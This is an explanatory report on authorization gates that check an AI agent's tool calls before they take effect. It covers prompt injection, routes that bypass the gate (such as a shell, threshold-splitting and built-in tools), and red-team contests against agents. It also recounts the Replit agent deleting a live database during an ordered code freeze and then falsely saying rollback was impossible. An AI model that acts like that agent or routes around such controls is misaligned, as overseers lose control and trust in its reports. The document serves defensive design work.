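# Objections to hardware authorization gates for AI agents and the replies to them

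## Hardware gates and the objections to them

A hardware authorization gate is a check outside an AI model that depends on a separate piece of hardware and must succeed before the model's action can take effect. Engineers propose such gates for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a shell, a browser, a database or a payment service. A software gate is the same kind of check run as ordinary software, on the agent's machine or another one. Uchibeke's *AI Agent Authorization* places one such gate, the Open Agent Passport, between the model's intent and the tool's execution. Both kinds of gate apply a policy, which is the set of written rules for allowing or refusing actions. They apply it at an enforcement point, the place where an action stops or goes through, such as a tool dispatcher, a payment interface or a motor's power line.

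Critics say hardware gates are slow, expensive, easy to bypass and tedious to use. Most of the relevant measurements come from software gates and apply only partly to hardware.

### Instructions and enforced rules

A language model on its own produces text. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with given arguments, and the scaffolding reads the request and runs the tool. Because ordinary software, not the model, accesses the database or the bank account, a gate can be placed between the model's request and the action.

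The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the restriction into its prompt, but this only adds text for the model to read. In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, during a code freeze that the user had ordered repeatedly, the agent ran a command that erased the records of about 1,200 executives and about as many companies from the live database. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* attributes the loss to a freeze that existed only as an instruction while the agent's credentials still worked. The same credential opened both the development system and the live one, and no person had seen the exact command before it ran.

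Nobody attacked that agent, but a common method of attack is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a page, file or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* why training alone cannot rule this out. The scaffolding typically joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the agent has fetched into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which a model works. The model applies the same learned function to all of them. The markers that separate system text from user text are tokens too, so an attacker can type them. Databases had a similar weakness when hostile text in a web form could run as a command. Developers fixed it by sending commands and values through separate channels, but the usual agent has only one channel.

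Bhattarai and Vu derive from this a theorem that if a system tells instructions from data by content alone, an attacker has a non-zero probability of passing data off as instructions. They only sketch the proof, and the probability could still be small. They grant that training can lower the rate of successful attacks, though it cannot guarantee that none will succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice but rejects the comparison with databases. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but NCSC considers a language model inherently confusable, so it advises operators to reduce the risk and the damage instead of waiting for a fix.

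In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary" and concludes that enforcement belongs where tool calls and network requests happen.

### A refund of 500 dollars

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes hardware gates, and Das has patents pending on the idea. In the paper's example, a customer support agent reads a complaint and writes a tool call to run `issue_refund` for customer 18422 with an amount of 500. At this point the refund is only text. Without a gate, the scaffolding would attach the company's payment key and send the request.

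When a hardware gate is used, software outside the model first turns the tool call into a fixed record. The record lists the agent, the tool and function, the customer, the amount, the stated purpose, the destination, the version of the policy in force, an expiry time and a nonce (a number used only once). Every later component uses only this record, not the conversation that led to it.

The policy check comes next. Das's test policy allows this one tool, purpose and destination, caps refunds at 500 dollars, and sets a threshold of 250 dollars for a slower, stricter check. A 500-dollar refund is therefore within the cap but must go through the stricter check. Microsoft's *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026), a design decision for a toolkit that governs agents, bars language models from the allow-or-deny step so that the same request always gets the same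 answer, and quickly. The drawback is that any nuanced reading of free text has to happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the rules.

If the record passes, the gate computes its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice comes out differently whenever the record differs, and signs the hash with a secret key. The result is an act-bound authorization: an approval valid for one exact action with its exact arguments, and void if any of them changes. Write *r* for the record, *H* for the hash function, *n* for the nonce, *t* for the expiry time, *s* for the name of the enforcement point and *k* for the signing key. Stripped to its core, the authorization is then

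`a = Sign_k( H(r), n, t, s )`

The payment interface receives *a* and a request *r′*. It pays only if the signature is valid, *H(r′)* equals the *H(r)* inside *a*, nobody has used *n* before, *t* has not passed, and *s* is the interface's name. In Das's design it also checks that nobody has changed the policy or revoked the permission since the signature. Then it marks the authorization as used and releases the money in one indivisible step, so that two copies arriving together cannot both succeed.

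A person's approval can take the same form. In UT Austin's version, it contains the request's fingerprint, the approver's identity, a nonce and an expiry time fifteen minutes away. Just before execution, the program also rechecks the facts the person relied on. For the refund, it would check that the customer hasn't already been paid back.

Suppose a compromised connector on the agent's machine changes 500 to 5,000 after the gate has signed. The payment interface hashes the request it received, finds that the result differs from the signed hash, and refuses the payment. The attacker cannot sign a new hash without the key, and sending the old authorization with the new request fails because the two don't match. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports an equivalent test on a software gate of the same name. None of 10,000 attempts to use an authorization issued for one action with a different action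 succeeded. This was a developer's test of its own product on one workstation, but the result is unsurprising because the mechanism is simple.

The protection a gate offers depends largely on what the signature covers. Silverlock points out that DPoP, an existing standard that ties an access token to a key, covers the method and address of a web request but not its body, where the amount would normally appear. Under that standard alone, the 5,000-dollar refund would look valid. Silverlock proposes freezing the complete request, authorizing the frozen version and executing that same version.

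Reordering the fields of a refund request would change its hash, and the gate would refuse a legitimate payment. Faramesh therefore puts every request into a standard form before hashing it. In Fatmi's worked example, this step removes a trailing space and an empty field. The signature does not protect anything that is removed, so an error in the step could make the gate treat two different actions as the same.

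None of this helps if the request was wrong from the start. If an injected message led the model to propose a 500-dollar refund for somebody who never bought anything, the authorization will match the fraudulent request exactly. This is a missed denial, in which the gate approves an action it should have refused. The opposite error is a false denial, in which the gate refuses an action that the responsible person would have allowed, such as a 520-dollar refund for a customer who had also paid for shipping. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that a gate can stop actions that the policy forbids, and they note that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

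### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a gate is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who would write their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those users was hostile and proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits the concept to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. An AI agent takes the place of the hostile user's program. Nobody can be sure what it will attempt, so the control has to lie outside it.

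Anderson set three requirements.

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If anyone can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

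The second requirement, now called complete mediation, is that every path to a protected effect passes through the gate. Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the time to show how easily a system loses this property. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to verify.

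The refund can fail in the same way. If the gate guards the refund tool but the agent also has a shell that can read the file containing the payment key, the agent can call the payment company directly and bypass the gate. The remedy requires both a credential broker, which holds passwords and keys for the agent and uses them only for approved calls, and a payment interface that refuses any request without a valid authorization. Das insists on the second part because a component that performs checks counts as an enforcement point only if the action is technically impossible to complete without it.

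Bhattarai and Vu also state a theorem that no model output can cause a forbidden action if such a gate's check is deterministic, correctly implemented, free of language models and applied on every path. The theorem nearly restates Anderson's requirements, and the difficulty is in meeting its conditions. Anderson also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor: reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications, and hardware that works properly.

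### Where hardware can enter

In 1972 the main argument for hardware was speed. Anderson thought that software checks might be enough for some applications, but that a computer open to general programming would need hardware support to run the checks efficiently. In gates for agents, hardware mainly serves the first requirement, resistance to tampering. The refund sequence runs without any special device. Das's published code is a Python program tested on an ordinary Linux machine, and Faramesh is also software. Hardware can be added in four places, and it protects against different things in each.

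Hardware can protect the policy check by running it in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is an area of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter its code and data. An attacker who has taken over the operating system still cannot raise the refund cap from 500 dollars to 50,000. The payment interface can also require an attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which code it is running, and reject authorizations from an altered copy. But the enclave depends on the rest of the machine for its facts. If the machine supplies a false purchase record for customer 18422, the correct code will approve the refund. The machine can also withhold the request from the enclave. No money moves in that case if the payment interface fails closed, meaning it refuses the action when the gate is unreachable, uncertain or broken.

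The signing key can be kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a separate device that holds cryptographic keys and signs with them without releasing them. A thief who copies the server's disk therefore still cannot sign. But someone who controls the program authorized to call the HSM has less need to steal the key, because the HSM will sign what that program submits. If the HSM receives only a hash, it cannot distinguish a refund of 500 dollars from one of 5,000. Das also allows the policy check itself to run in an HSM, which can then examine the full record and refuse to sign.

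A person can approve an agent's request on separate hardware, such as a security key, a small device that signs a challenge when a person touches it. Malware or an agent acting alone cannot supply that physical touch. However, the touch does not show what the person thought they were approving. A plain security key has no display, so the person has to trust the laptop's. If the laptop shows 50 dollars and sends the key a challenge for 5,000, the signature will be valid for 5,000. A device with its own screen reduces this risk if it can decode the request into something readable and the person reads it. Even a request for a small action can be long. UT Austin's sample request to release a single university quiz includes the operation, the course, the student, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and the conditions that must still hold.

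The last place is the physical signal path. AI², a company with a product in development, proposes hardware that enforces authorization there. A simple version is a relay in a motor's power line. As long as the motor has no second supply, its current must pass through the relay whichever program issued the command and by whatever route, including routes nobody thought of. The wiring therefore provides complete mediation, whereas an enclave, an HSM or a security key relies on an enforcement point elsewhere. The weakness is that a current carries no information about purpose or permission. A relay can hold a motor still until a signed authorization arrives, but something else must judge whether the movement is a good idea. Refunds have no wire of their own, so cutting the payment server's network cable to block one would also stop every customer's payment.

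### Eight objections and the usual replies

Only the complaint about breakable hardware applies solely to hardware gates, although cost is a bigger concern when there are devices to buy and maintain. Designers of gates raise some of the objections themselves. Silverlock concedes that a broad policy will block benign activity as well as malicious activity, and compares constant approval prompts to those of Windows User Account Control, which appeared so often that people stopped reading them. Reichwein, who writes in support of AI²'s product, answers the argument from better models by saying that they will replace much of the software that coordinates agents, but that being more capable does not give a model authority to act.

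| Objection | Usual reply |
|---|---|
| **Delay.** Agents make many tool calls at machine speed, and a check before each one slows the work. | Fixed rules need no language model and run quickly. Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision, and under 9.61 milliseconds in 95% of cases, on a software gate. |
| **Bypass through tools.** An agent that meets a refusal at one tool can reach the same effect through a shell, a browser or another plugin. | Place the enforcement point at the effect itself, as Das requires, so that every route needs an authorization. Silverlock adds separate controls on network traffic. |
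| **False denials.** Nobody can write rules in advance for all legitimate work, so the gate will stop tasks that the responsible person wanted done. | Refusals are evidence for improving the policy. Silverlock has a person review them and applies any wider permission only to later tasks. |
| **Cost.** Gates require devices, integration work and people to write and maintain the rules. | Fixed rules are cheap to run, according to Microsoft, and Silverlock writes one policy for each type of task instead of one for each run. |
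| **Approval fatigue.** People who face a stream of harmless requests begin to approve without reading. | Let rules settle routine actions and keep human approval for the few that warrant it. |
| **Approval of what cannot be interpreted.** A person may sign a hash or a technical message without being able to tell what it will do. | Show the exact targets, values and conditions in readable form, and bind the signature to them, as UT Austin teaches. |
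| **Breakable hardware.** Enclaves and other protected devices have flaws of their own, and a gate that rests on them falls with them. | Breaking hardware takes more effort than altering software. Das would also withhold authorization whenever the integrity of the protected component is in doubt. |
| **Better models make gates unnecessary.** A sufficiently reliable model will follow its instructions and resist manipulation without an outside check. | Training lowers the rate of failure without giving a guarantee, as Bhattarai and Vu argue, and for Reichwein capability does not confer authority. |

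## Two hardware proposals and their authors' replies

Two inventors published designs for hardware gates in 2026 and replied in writing to objections. Both have a financial interest in their designs. Das lists six pending international patent applications connected with the design. David Reichwein is the founder and chief executive of AI², which advertises a "patent-pending" architecture and 90-minute briefings for executives. Their documents are good evidence of what they propose and claim, but weak evidence that the designs work.

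Das's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An individual's draft is not an IETF standard and expires within six months. The IETF states in its notice that people should cite drafts only as work in progress. Das answers objections at length in a companion draft, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability* (Das, 2026), about a dispute between Apple and the European Commission over how much access rival AI assistants should have to an iPhone.

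### Das's two checks

In Das's design, the 500-dollar refund has to pass two components. The protected enforcement domain applies the policy and issues the authorization. The finality sink, here the payment interface, is the enforcement point. It checks the authorization again immediately before the money moves, and the authorization has no effect without this check. Das allows the protected enforcement domain to be a secure enclave, an HSM, a secure controller or a protected operating system service. Such a service can be ordinary software, so a product could follow the draft without special hardware.

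The second check guards against a correct approval being attached to the wrong action. In the companion draft's example, a secure enclave approves a message to Alice, and a compromised operating system then replaces her address with an attacker's. If the messaging program accepts the approval, the attacker gets the message. Das wants the sink to determine the recipient and content from the message it is about to send, not from another program's description of it. For a file, the sink would hash the bytes about to leave the device.

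Checking that the file sent is the one approved is harder than comparing two records, because software may compress, encode or encrypt the file in between, and each step changes the hash. Das's rule is to put the sink at the last point before anything leaves where it can still identify the content. For an encrypted transfer, that is just before encryption.

Das also wants to make a stolen authorization useless. Many web services use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Under Das's scheme, the requester must also prove possession of a separate secret key, so a thief who copies only the authorization cannot use it. Hardware would help by keeping that key where other programs cannot copy it. Das's published program keeps the key in ordinary memory, where a thief who can read the authorization may well be able to read the key too.

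### Single use, revocation and failing closed

Das tested the single-use rule with 100 simultaneous attempts spread over 16 threads, and exactly one succeeded. An attacker might instead restore an old copy of the list of used authorizations, which would make a used authorization look unused. To prevent this, Das proposes protected storage, such as a hardware counter that can only go up.

The published program could also crash partway through a refund. It marks the authorization as used and then carries out the action. If it stops between the two steps, the customer has no refund and the authorization is gone. If it stops slightly later, the money may have moved without the program recording it, and a new authorization could pay the customer twice. Das acknowledges the problem and suggests, among other things, giving each payment an identifier so that the payment company can recognize a repeat.

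Revocation relies on numbered versions. The test configuration has policy version 481 and revocation version 12, and each authorization carries the versions in force when the gate issued it. Suppose the gate signs an authorization for a refund, and a second later a manager withdraws the agent's right to make refunds. The revocation version rises to 13, and the sink refuses the payment because the authorization still carries 12. This works only if the sink has the current revocation version.

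If a timeout or a network failure keeps that number from the sink, the design fails closed. The companion draft concedes that this lets attackers stop legitimate work, for instance by flooding the gate with requests. Das proposes quotas for each requester and reserved capacity for critical actions. The gate could also issue a lease in advance, so that a device that loses its connection can still take a few kinds of action, up to a fixed number and for a limited time. When the lease runs out, the device refuses further actions. These measures reduce interruptions, but an operator who chooses to fail closed still has to accept some.

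### The fast path and the slow path

Das doesn't want every action to go through the most demanding check. On the fast path, the gate uses a policy and other data it already holds locally. On the slow path, it can require a fresh attestation, a check against sanctions lists or a person's approval. The second check at the sink applies on both paths. In the test policy, only refunds below the 250-dollar threshold take the fast path. New tools, changed destinations and writes to live systems would also take the slow path. Approval on the slow path can set limits within which similar actions take the fast path for a short time.

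An agent can get around a fixed threshold by splitting one action into several smaller ones. If it wants to pay out 498 dollars without the stricter check, it can make two refunds of 249 dollars, each within the rules. Das raises a larger version of this problem, in which an agent makes 10,000 separate authorized reads of a database and ends up with the whole database. The proposed answer is a running total in protected storage that the agent cannot reset by restarting or changing its name. For refunds, this might be a daily limit for each customer. Das's published program checks the amount of each action, but its listed checks do not include a running total.

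### Reichwein's chip and theorem

Reichwein's proposal also has two parts. The Permission Control Runtime is software that issues signed tokens for permitted actions, and the Quadzistor is a lattice of logic on a chip that opens or blocks a signal line. Reichwein's design acts on the wire itself, like a relay in a motor's power line, whereas Das's ends at an interface that has to check an authorization correctly.

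The mathematical argument is in *Closing the Authorization Gap* (Reichwein, 2026). Earlier versions relied on an idealized oracle, a component that simply knows whether an action is safe. The June 2026 edition replaces it with deterministic functions of bounded size, compiled into hardware, and offers a proof that holds under those bounds. An enforcement theorem of this kind has the form

`for every action x: if P(x) = refuse, then the line stays blocked`

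where *P* is the policy and *x* includes the facts on which the decision depends. The statement must hold whatever the model outputs.

Reichwein supports it with two established ideas. One is non-interference, which in computer security means that activity on one side of a boundary makes no difference on the other. Applied to a gate, it would mean that a model can submit a request but cannot otherwise influence how the chip judges that request. The other is reachability analysis, which deals with the delay between a check and the action. If a robot arm moves at one metre per second and 50 milliseconds pass between the check and the next movement, the arm may be five centimetres from where the gate assumed it was. A reachability calculation covers every position the arm could have reached by then, and the gate permits the movement only if it is safe from every one of those positions.

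Like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, this one applies only to a system that meets its assumptions. It would not cover a manufacturing fault, a false sensor reading or a second wire to the motor.

### Enforcing a policy and choosing the right one

Reichwein concedes that the theorem proves that the gate enforces the policy, not that the policy is right. The policy, *P* in the formula, is given at the start, and no part of the proof tests it. If somebody types a refund cap of 5,000 dollars where the company wanted 500, the gate will enforce that cap, and better hardware would only make the mistake harder to get around.

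Das makes the same concession about Apple. If the company that builds the phone also writes the policy, hardware can make an unfair policy "more strongly enforceable". Apple could write rules that favour Siri over its competitors, and a secure enclave would enforce them as written. Das suggests that several parties should have to sign a policy before it takes effect, and that the phone maker should publish a fingerprint of each version. Outsiders could then establish which rules were in force and when they changed, though they would still have to judge whether the rules were good.

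The gate also cannot detect intentions. The refund record has a field for the purpose, and the agent, or software acting for it, may write "customer refund" there whatever the money is for. Das accepts that such a label does not prove the real purpose and only helps the gate select which rules to apply. For payments and other serious actions, the companion draft recommends that the user confirm the action on a protected screen.

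Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, describe a similarly named gap but measure it from what the person in charge intends. This is a stricter standard than a written policy, which can only approximate that intention. A hardware gate can prevent actions that violate the policy, but it does not remove the difference between the policy and the intention.

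### Replies on delay, complexity, old equipment and better models

Das's main reply on delay is that an agent's internal work, such as planning, summarizing or drafting an email, needs no check because it has no outside effect. Each action that does have an outside effect, such as releasing protected calendar data, exporting a file or sending the email, needs its own authorization. A large file sent in thousands of packets counts as one action as long as the file, the destination and the total size stay within the approved limits. The gate can also prepare for the next action while the current one is still running, for example by refreshing an attestation, which is safe because the preparation does not authorize anything.

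Das adds that phone users will not notice the checks, because reading and confirming a screen takes between half a second and five seconds. That is plausible for somebody sending a message, but it doesn't apply to an agent that processes refunds overnight, when nobody is looking at a screen and each check lengthens the job.

Reichwein (2026) answers the objection by using speed as an argument for hardware gates. He estimates that agents act more than 100 to 10,000 times faster than people and software supervise them, and concludes that control has to move into hardware. This is a reason to want a fast gate, but it doesn't show how fast his own gate is in a working system.

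Das responds to the complexity objection by keeping the protected part small. It would handle hashes, keys, counters and version numbers, and leave language, large files and general policy reasoning to other components. This follows Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyze. But the draft also requires the protected part to establish whether the requesting program is intact, whether the user meant this recipient and whether the data may cross a border. If other software works out the answers, the protected part has to trust that software. Das acknowledges this problem in general terms, writing that hardware does not turn an untrusted statement into a true one. Das prefers facts that the hardware can measure itself, such as a file's hash, but the hardware cannot measure everything the protected part must establish.

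Applications add another kind of complexity because they can do thousands of things. Das proposes reducing these to a short list of effects, such as sending a message, making a payment or releasing a password. Booking a trip would then consist of a released credential, a request to an outside service and a payment. Das admits that asking the user to approve every step would be very tiresome, while a fixed template for trips would shut out travel services that work differently. The gate might also permit the first two steps and refuse the third. It cannot undo completed steps, so the draft advises doing the least reversible step last.

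Das partly concedes the objection about older equipment. Devices that already have suitable secure hardware could get some protection from a software update. Stronger protection would need new firmware in the parts that control storage, networking and the display, and the strongest would need new chips. Das estimates that designing a chip takes three to five years and its adoption another seven to ten. Some components in existing phones, such as the modem, may be able to reach data without passing through the gate, and Das accepts that nobody can prove every such path is closed on current hardware.

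A gate on the signal line has an advantage here because an old motor stops when its signal disappears, even if it cannot process a token. Reichwein's hardware is still at an early stage, though. *How Deterministic Control Systems May Redefine Computing and Autonomous AI*, a promotional article about his work, reports prototypes running on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It lists an emulation of a more advanced lattice as planned for the following 12 to 18 months, with full integration with leading AI models after that. In a brief for executives and investors dated May 2026, AI² had claimed that it had already closed the gap in hardware. A working prototype of the gate's logic would be real progress, but it is still far from a tested product.

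Both inventors reject the idea that better models will make gates unnecessary. Reichwein argues that training, monitoring and similar safeguards are probabilistic, like the model itself. Das argues that a more capable model may attempt more. Das describes, without giving a source, an agent that tried to change a live system after an upgrade to a newer model. The older model had never tried this with the same tools, permissions and prompts. The companion draft adds that a gate does not have to predict what a model will write, since it can check the tool, the destination and the amount in the finished request. These arguments support a check outside the model, but that check could be a software gate. The case for hardware depends on whether an attacker can tamper with that software.

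### The speed claims and the tests behind them

Das reports that a published Python program passed all 58 of its tests. Of these, 25 cover the main sequence and the sink, 20 cover the policy and failing closed, 12 cover variations such as a different signature method, and one checks the list of error codes. Many tests change a single detail after the gate has issued an authorization, such as the destination, the tool or the purpose, and confirm that the sink then refuses. In one test, an authorization issued for the tool dispatcher fails when the program presents it to the interface for shell commands.

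The tests show that the sequence can be built and that the program behaves as Das describes in the tested cases. They provide no evidence about hardware, because the protected domain, the requester and the sink are all objects in one ordinary software environment, the keys are software keys, and the attestation is a field that the test sets to pass or fail. Das acknowledges all this and adds that nobody has verified the code mathematically.

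The inventors' speed figures describe quite different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 milliseconds (median) | The complete sequence inside one Python program, without a network or a real payment | Das's measurement over 5,000 runs, with software keys |
| 1 to 20 milliseconds | Local protected checks on the fast path | An example given by Das, not a requirement |
| 10 to 15 milliseconds, then 5 to 8 | Approval in a phone's secure enclave, then the check at the sink | Das's estimate, which nobody has independently benchmarked |
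| 100 to 500 milliseconds | Asking a remote server whether a permission is still valid | Das's estimate |
| Under 5 microseconds | The gate's logic settling on a programmable chip | Reichwein's claim |

Reichwein's figure is about 80 times shorter than Das's measured median, but it covers much less. When a request arrives, the electrical signals in a circuit need a moment to reach stable values, and the settling time is the length of that moment. Before then, something has to collect the facts, put the request into a standard form, apply the policy and sign a token. Something also has to verify the signature. The delay that an agent experiences is the sum:

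`total = fetching facts + policy check + signing + transport + verification + gate`

By Das's estimates, the last term, the gate's settling time, may matter little. The approval and the sink check together take 15 to 23 milliseconds, and a remote revocation check brings the total to between 115 and 523 milliseconds. A gate that settles in 5 microseconds would raise the lower total from 115 to 115.005 milliseconds. Over a job with 200 checked actions in a row, all these steps would add between 23 seconds and almost two minutes, including one millisecond for the gate.

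Verifying a signature can by itself take longer than the gate. Das estimates that verifying a public-key signature on a phone takes one to two milliseconds with suitable hardware, which is 200 to 400 times Reichwein's figure, and 20 to 50 milliseconds without such hardware. A check based on a shared secret could take only a few microseconds, but then the component that verifies tokens also holds the secret needed to forge them. A microsecond gate is still useful where a machine has to stop quickly and the chip already has everything required for the decision.

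The easiest way to avoid the remote check is to store its result. Das suggests storing the revocation status for hours or even days, with a cautious default once the stored copy is out of date. In the same draft, Das lists out-of-date revocation status among the conditions under which the design fails. If a user withdraws an assistant's permission at nine in the morning and the phone next updates its copy at five in the afternoon, the assistant could keep acting on that permission for eight hours. Updating more often shortens this period but brings back some of the delay. The companion draft does not settle how an operator should choose the interval.

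No independent replication of either inventor's results is known. Das's software figures would be fairly easy to check, because the code is public and comes with instructions for repeating the tests and the benchmark. For a real deployment, Das recommends measuring HSM signing, secure enclave checks, remote attestation, payment authorization and behaviour during failures, but reports no timings for any of these.

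## Delay and attack success in three experiments with gates

Three experiments published in 2026 measured how long a gate takes to decide and how often attacks on an agent succeed. All three gates are software. One can call an HSM, but its published tests do not include a physical HSM, so the hardware speeds below come from manufacturers' figures.

### A strict policy and a 5,000-dollar prize

Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the Open Agent Passport, tested this gate in a public contest (*Before the Tool Call*, 2026). Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, and the hardest level had a $5,000 prize.

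The easiest level had a permissive policy, with high limits and no restriction on who received the money. Participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6%. The gate refused only five calls. Most of the protection came from the model, which wrote no transfer call in 202 attempts. The hardest level used the same model with a restrictive policy, and none of 879 attempts succeeded.

Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in 879 attempts would then be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 879 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

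`(1 − p)^879 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0034, or 0.34%`

The real uncertainty is larger, because the attempts were not independent. The two levels had 1,667 attempts, but the whole contest had 1,151 sessions, so some people must have tried more than once in a session. Participants also relied mainly on persuasion and could not see the policy. An attack on the software that calls the gate would be a different test.

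The gate ran at both levels, so the contest compared two policies and had no condition without a gate. Participants chose their level instead of being assigned one at random, and Uchibeke acknowledges that the hardest level attracted more persistent attackers.

The paper is also unclear about what the strict policy allowed. It describes the policy in one place as giving the agent no capabilities and a limit of 0 dollars, and in another as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits. Under the first description, the gate would refuse every transfer, including those a customer wanted, and a bank could get the same result by removing the transfer tool. The refusal records fit the first description better, since 1,453 of the 2,419 refusals across all levels were for a capability the agent did not have. The contest is good evidence that persuading the model did not change the gate's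 decision, but weak evidence that a gate can stop attacks while normal banking continues.

Uchibeke also timed 1,000 requests in each of several configurations. On the company's server, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than about 63. The server spent roughly 20 milliseconds looking up the agent's permissions, 15 applying the policy, 10 signing the decision and 8 handling the web request. These figures exclude the network trip between the agent and the server. Running the gate locally avoids that trip, but the median rose to 174 milliseconds because it took time to start a separate Python process.

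### aiAuthZ and 15 models

The Open Agent Passport checks what an agent may do, but not who sent the message it is acting on. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) adds that check in a software gate on a separate machine. The user's program signs each message with a secret key that the gate also holds. By default, the gate accepts a message only if the signature is valid, the nonce is new and the timestamp is within five minutes of the current time. An injected document written in the owner's name would lack a valid signature. Every later tool call must carry the identifier of the latest accepted message. The gate then applies the rules for that user's role and checks details such as file paths, web addresses and recipients.

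Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks testing live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and Kodathala counted a failure if the model wrote the dangerous tool call even once. Fourteen models completed all eight scenarios and refused between 38% and 100% of them. The other model, Qwen3 Max, completed four and refused one.

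With the gate in place, no dangerous call got through from any model. This was bound to happen, because Kodathala had made the caller a non-owner and reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledged this and argued that the useful result is that the outcome no longer depends on the choice of model.

A more informative comparison used nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*. The full set of checks stopped all nine, while rules based only on the action, in the style of the Open Agent Passport, stopped four. In the other five, an outsider posed as the owner and asked for something the owner was allowed to do. A rule that does not check who sent the request has to either let the impostor through or block the owner too. Kodathala rebuilt the Passport's policy logic for this comparison and did not run the Passport itself.

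None of these results covers calls that avoid the gate. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools switched on in two agent systems, the model used those tools and never went through the gate.

The reported decision time is between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds. The paper describes the timed step as a local policy evaluation, which it says in one place includes two encrypted database writes, and lists no network time. But the design depends on keeping the gate off the agent's machine, so a real deployment needs a network trip for every call. A one-millisecond trip would take more than 30 times as long as the slowest reported decision. Kodathala also ran the gate on its own virtual machine, where it refused a non-owner's shell command, but reports no timing for that setup. The paper's comparison of its local time with Uchibeke's 53 milliseconds is uneven because Uchibeke's figure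 includes a permission lookup, a public-key signature and the handling of a web request.

### Signing a whole job in advance

In the third design, a person signs the complete list of permitted steps before the agent starts. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quarterly financial report. The agent may retrieve the ledger, payroll and tax records, draft the report, wait for a human reviewer, fetch the approved version and submit it to two named recipients.

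Each step has a template that names the tool and the arguments it may take. The person's software works backwards from the last step and attaches to each template the hash of the block that follows. Write *T* for a template, *B* for a block, *H* for the hash function and *k* for the number of blocks:

`B_i = T_i followed by H(B_{i+1})`

`head = H(B_1), k, Sign( H(B_1), k )`

If an attacker changes the fifth block, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. Changing the fourth block to match would break the link from the third, and so on up to the signed head. A single signature therefore protects all the steps and their order.

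When the job runs, a cryptographic server verifies the signature once, then releases one template at a time. It compares the agent's tool call with the released template and refuses the call if they do not match. An account number must match exactly, while a list of recipients may come in any order. Invoices may also come in any order, but the server counts duplicates because two identical charges differ from one. If the agent follows an instruction hidden in the tax records and tries to email the report to an outsider, the server refuses the call because no template permits that email.

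The drawback is that somebody has to know the steps beforehand. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that explore freely, such as research and coding assistants.

One experiment tested the design on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with prompt injection attacks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 69.4% of runs for both DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5-Chat. The server cut both rates to zero. DeepSeek-Chat's success on normal tasks fell from 83.3% to 75.0%, while GPT-5-Chat's stayed at 58.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the attack rate fell from 44.4% to 8.3%. The remaining successes all came from one attack that only needed the model to mention a certain hotel, which a gate on tool calls cannot prevent.

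The cryptography is fast. Over 1,000 repetitions, verifying the signature took a median of 0.54 milliseconds, each further block took 0.14, and checking the complete five-step job took less than 1.2. But jobs under attack took about 18 times as long overall, because refusals stopped the work and the model had to plan again. An attacker who cannot get a harmful action past the gate can still use refusals to delay legitimate work.

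The prototype is a Python program that can pass cryptographic operations to a hardware security module (HSM) through PKCS#11, a standard interface for such devices. Yubico's *YubiHSM 2 Device Specifications* lists both PKCS#11 and Ed25519, the type of signature the prototype uses. However, Weng and colleagues report no test with a physical HSM, so their timings are for software. An HSM would be more useful for protecting the person's signing key, which is used before the job begins, than for verifying signatures, which requires only a public key.

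### How fast an HSM signs

HSMs range from a small part of a chip to a separate machine on a network. Microchip's *12.2 Performance* gives figures for one built into a chip. Signing with P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key, takes 2.9 milliseconds, and verifying takes 3.1. With the longer P-384 key, the times are 7.2 and 8.5 milliseconds. Hashing adds little to this, since a 1,000-byte record would take about eight millionths of a second at the listed speed.

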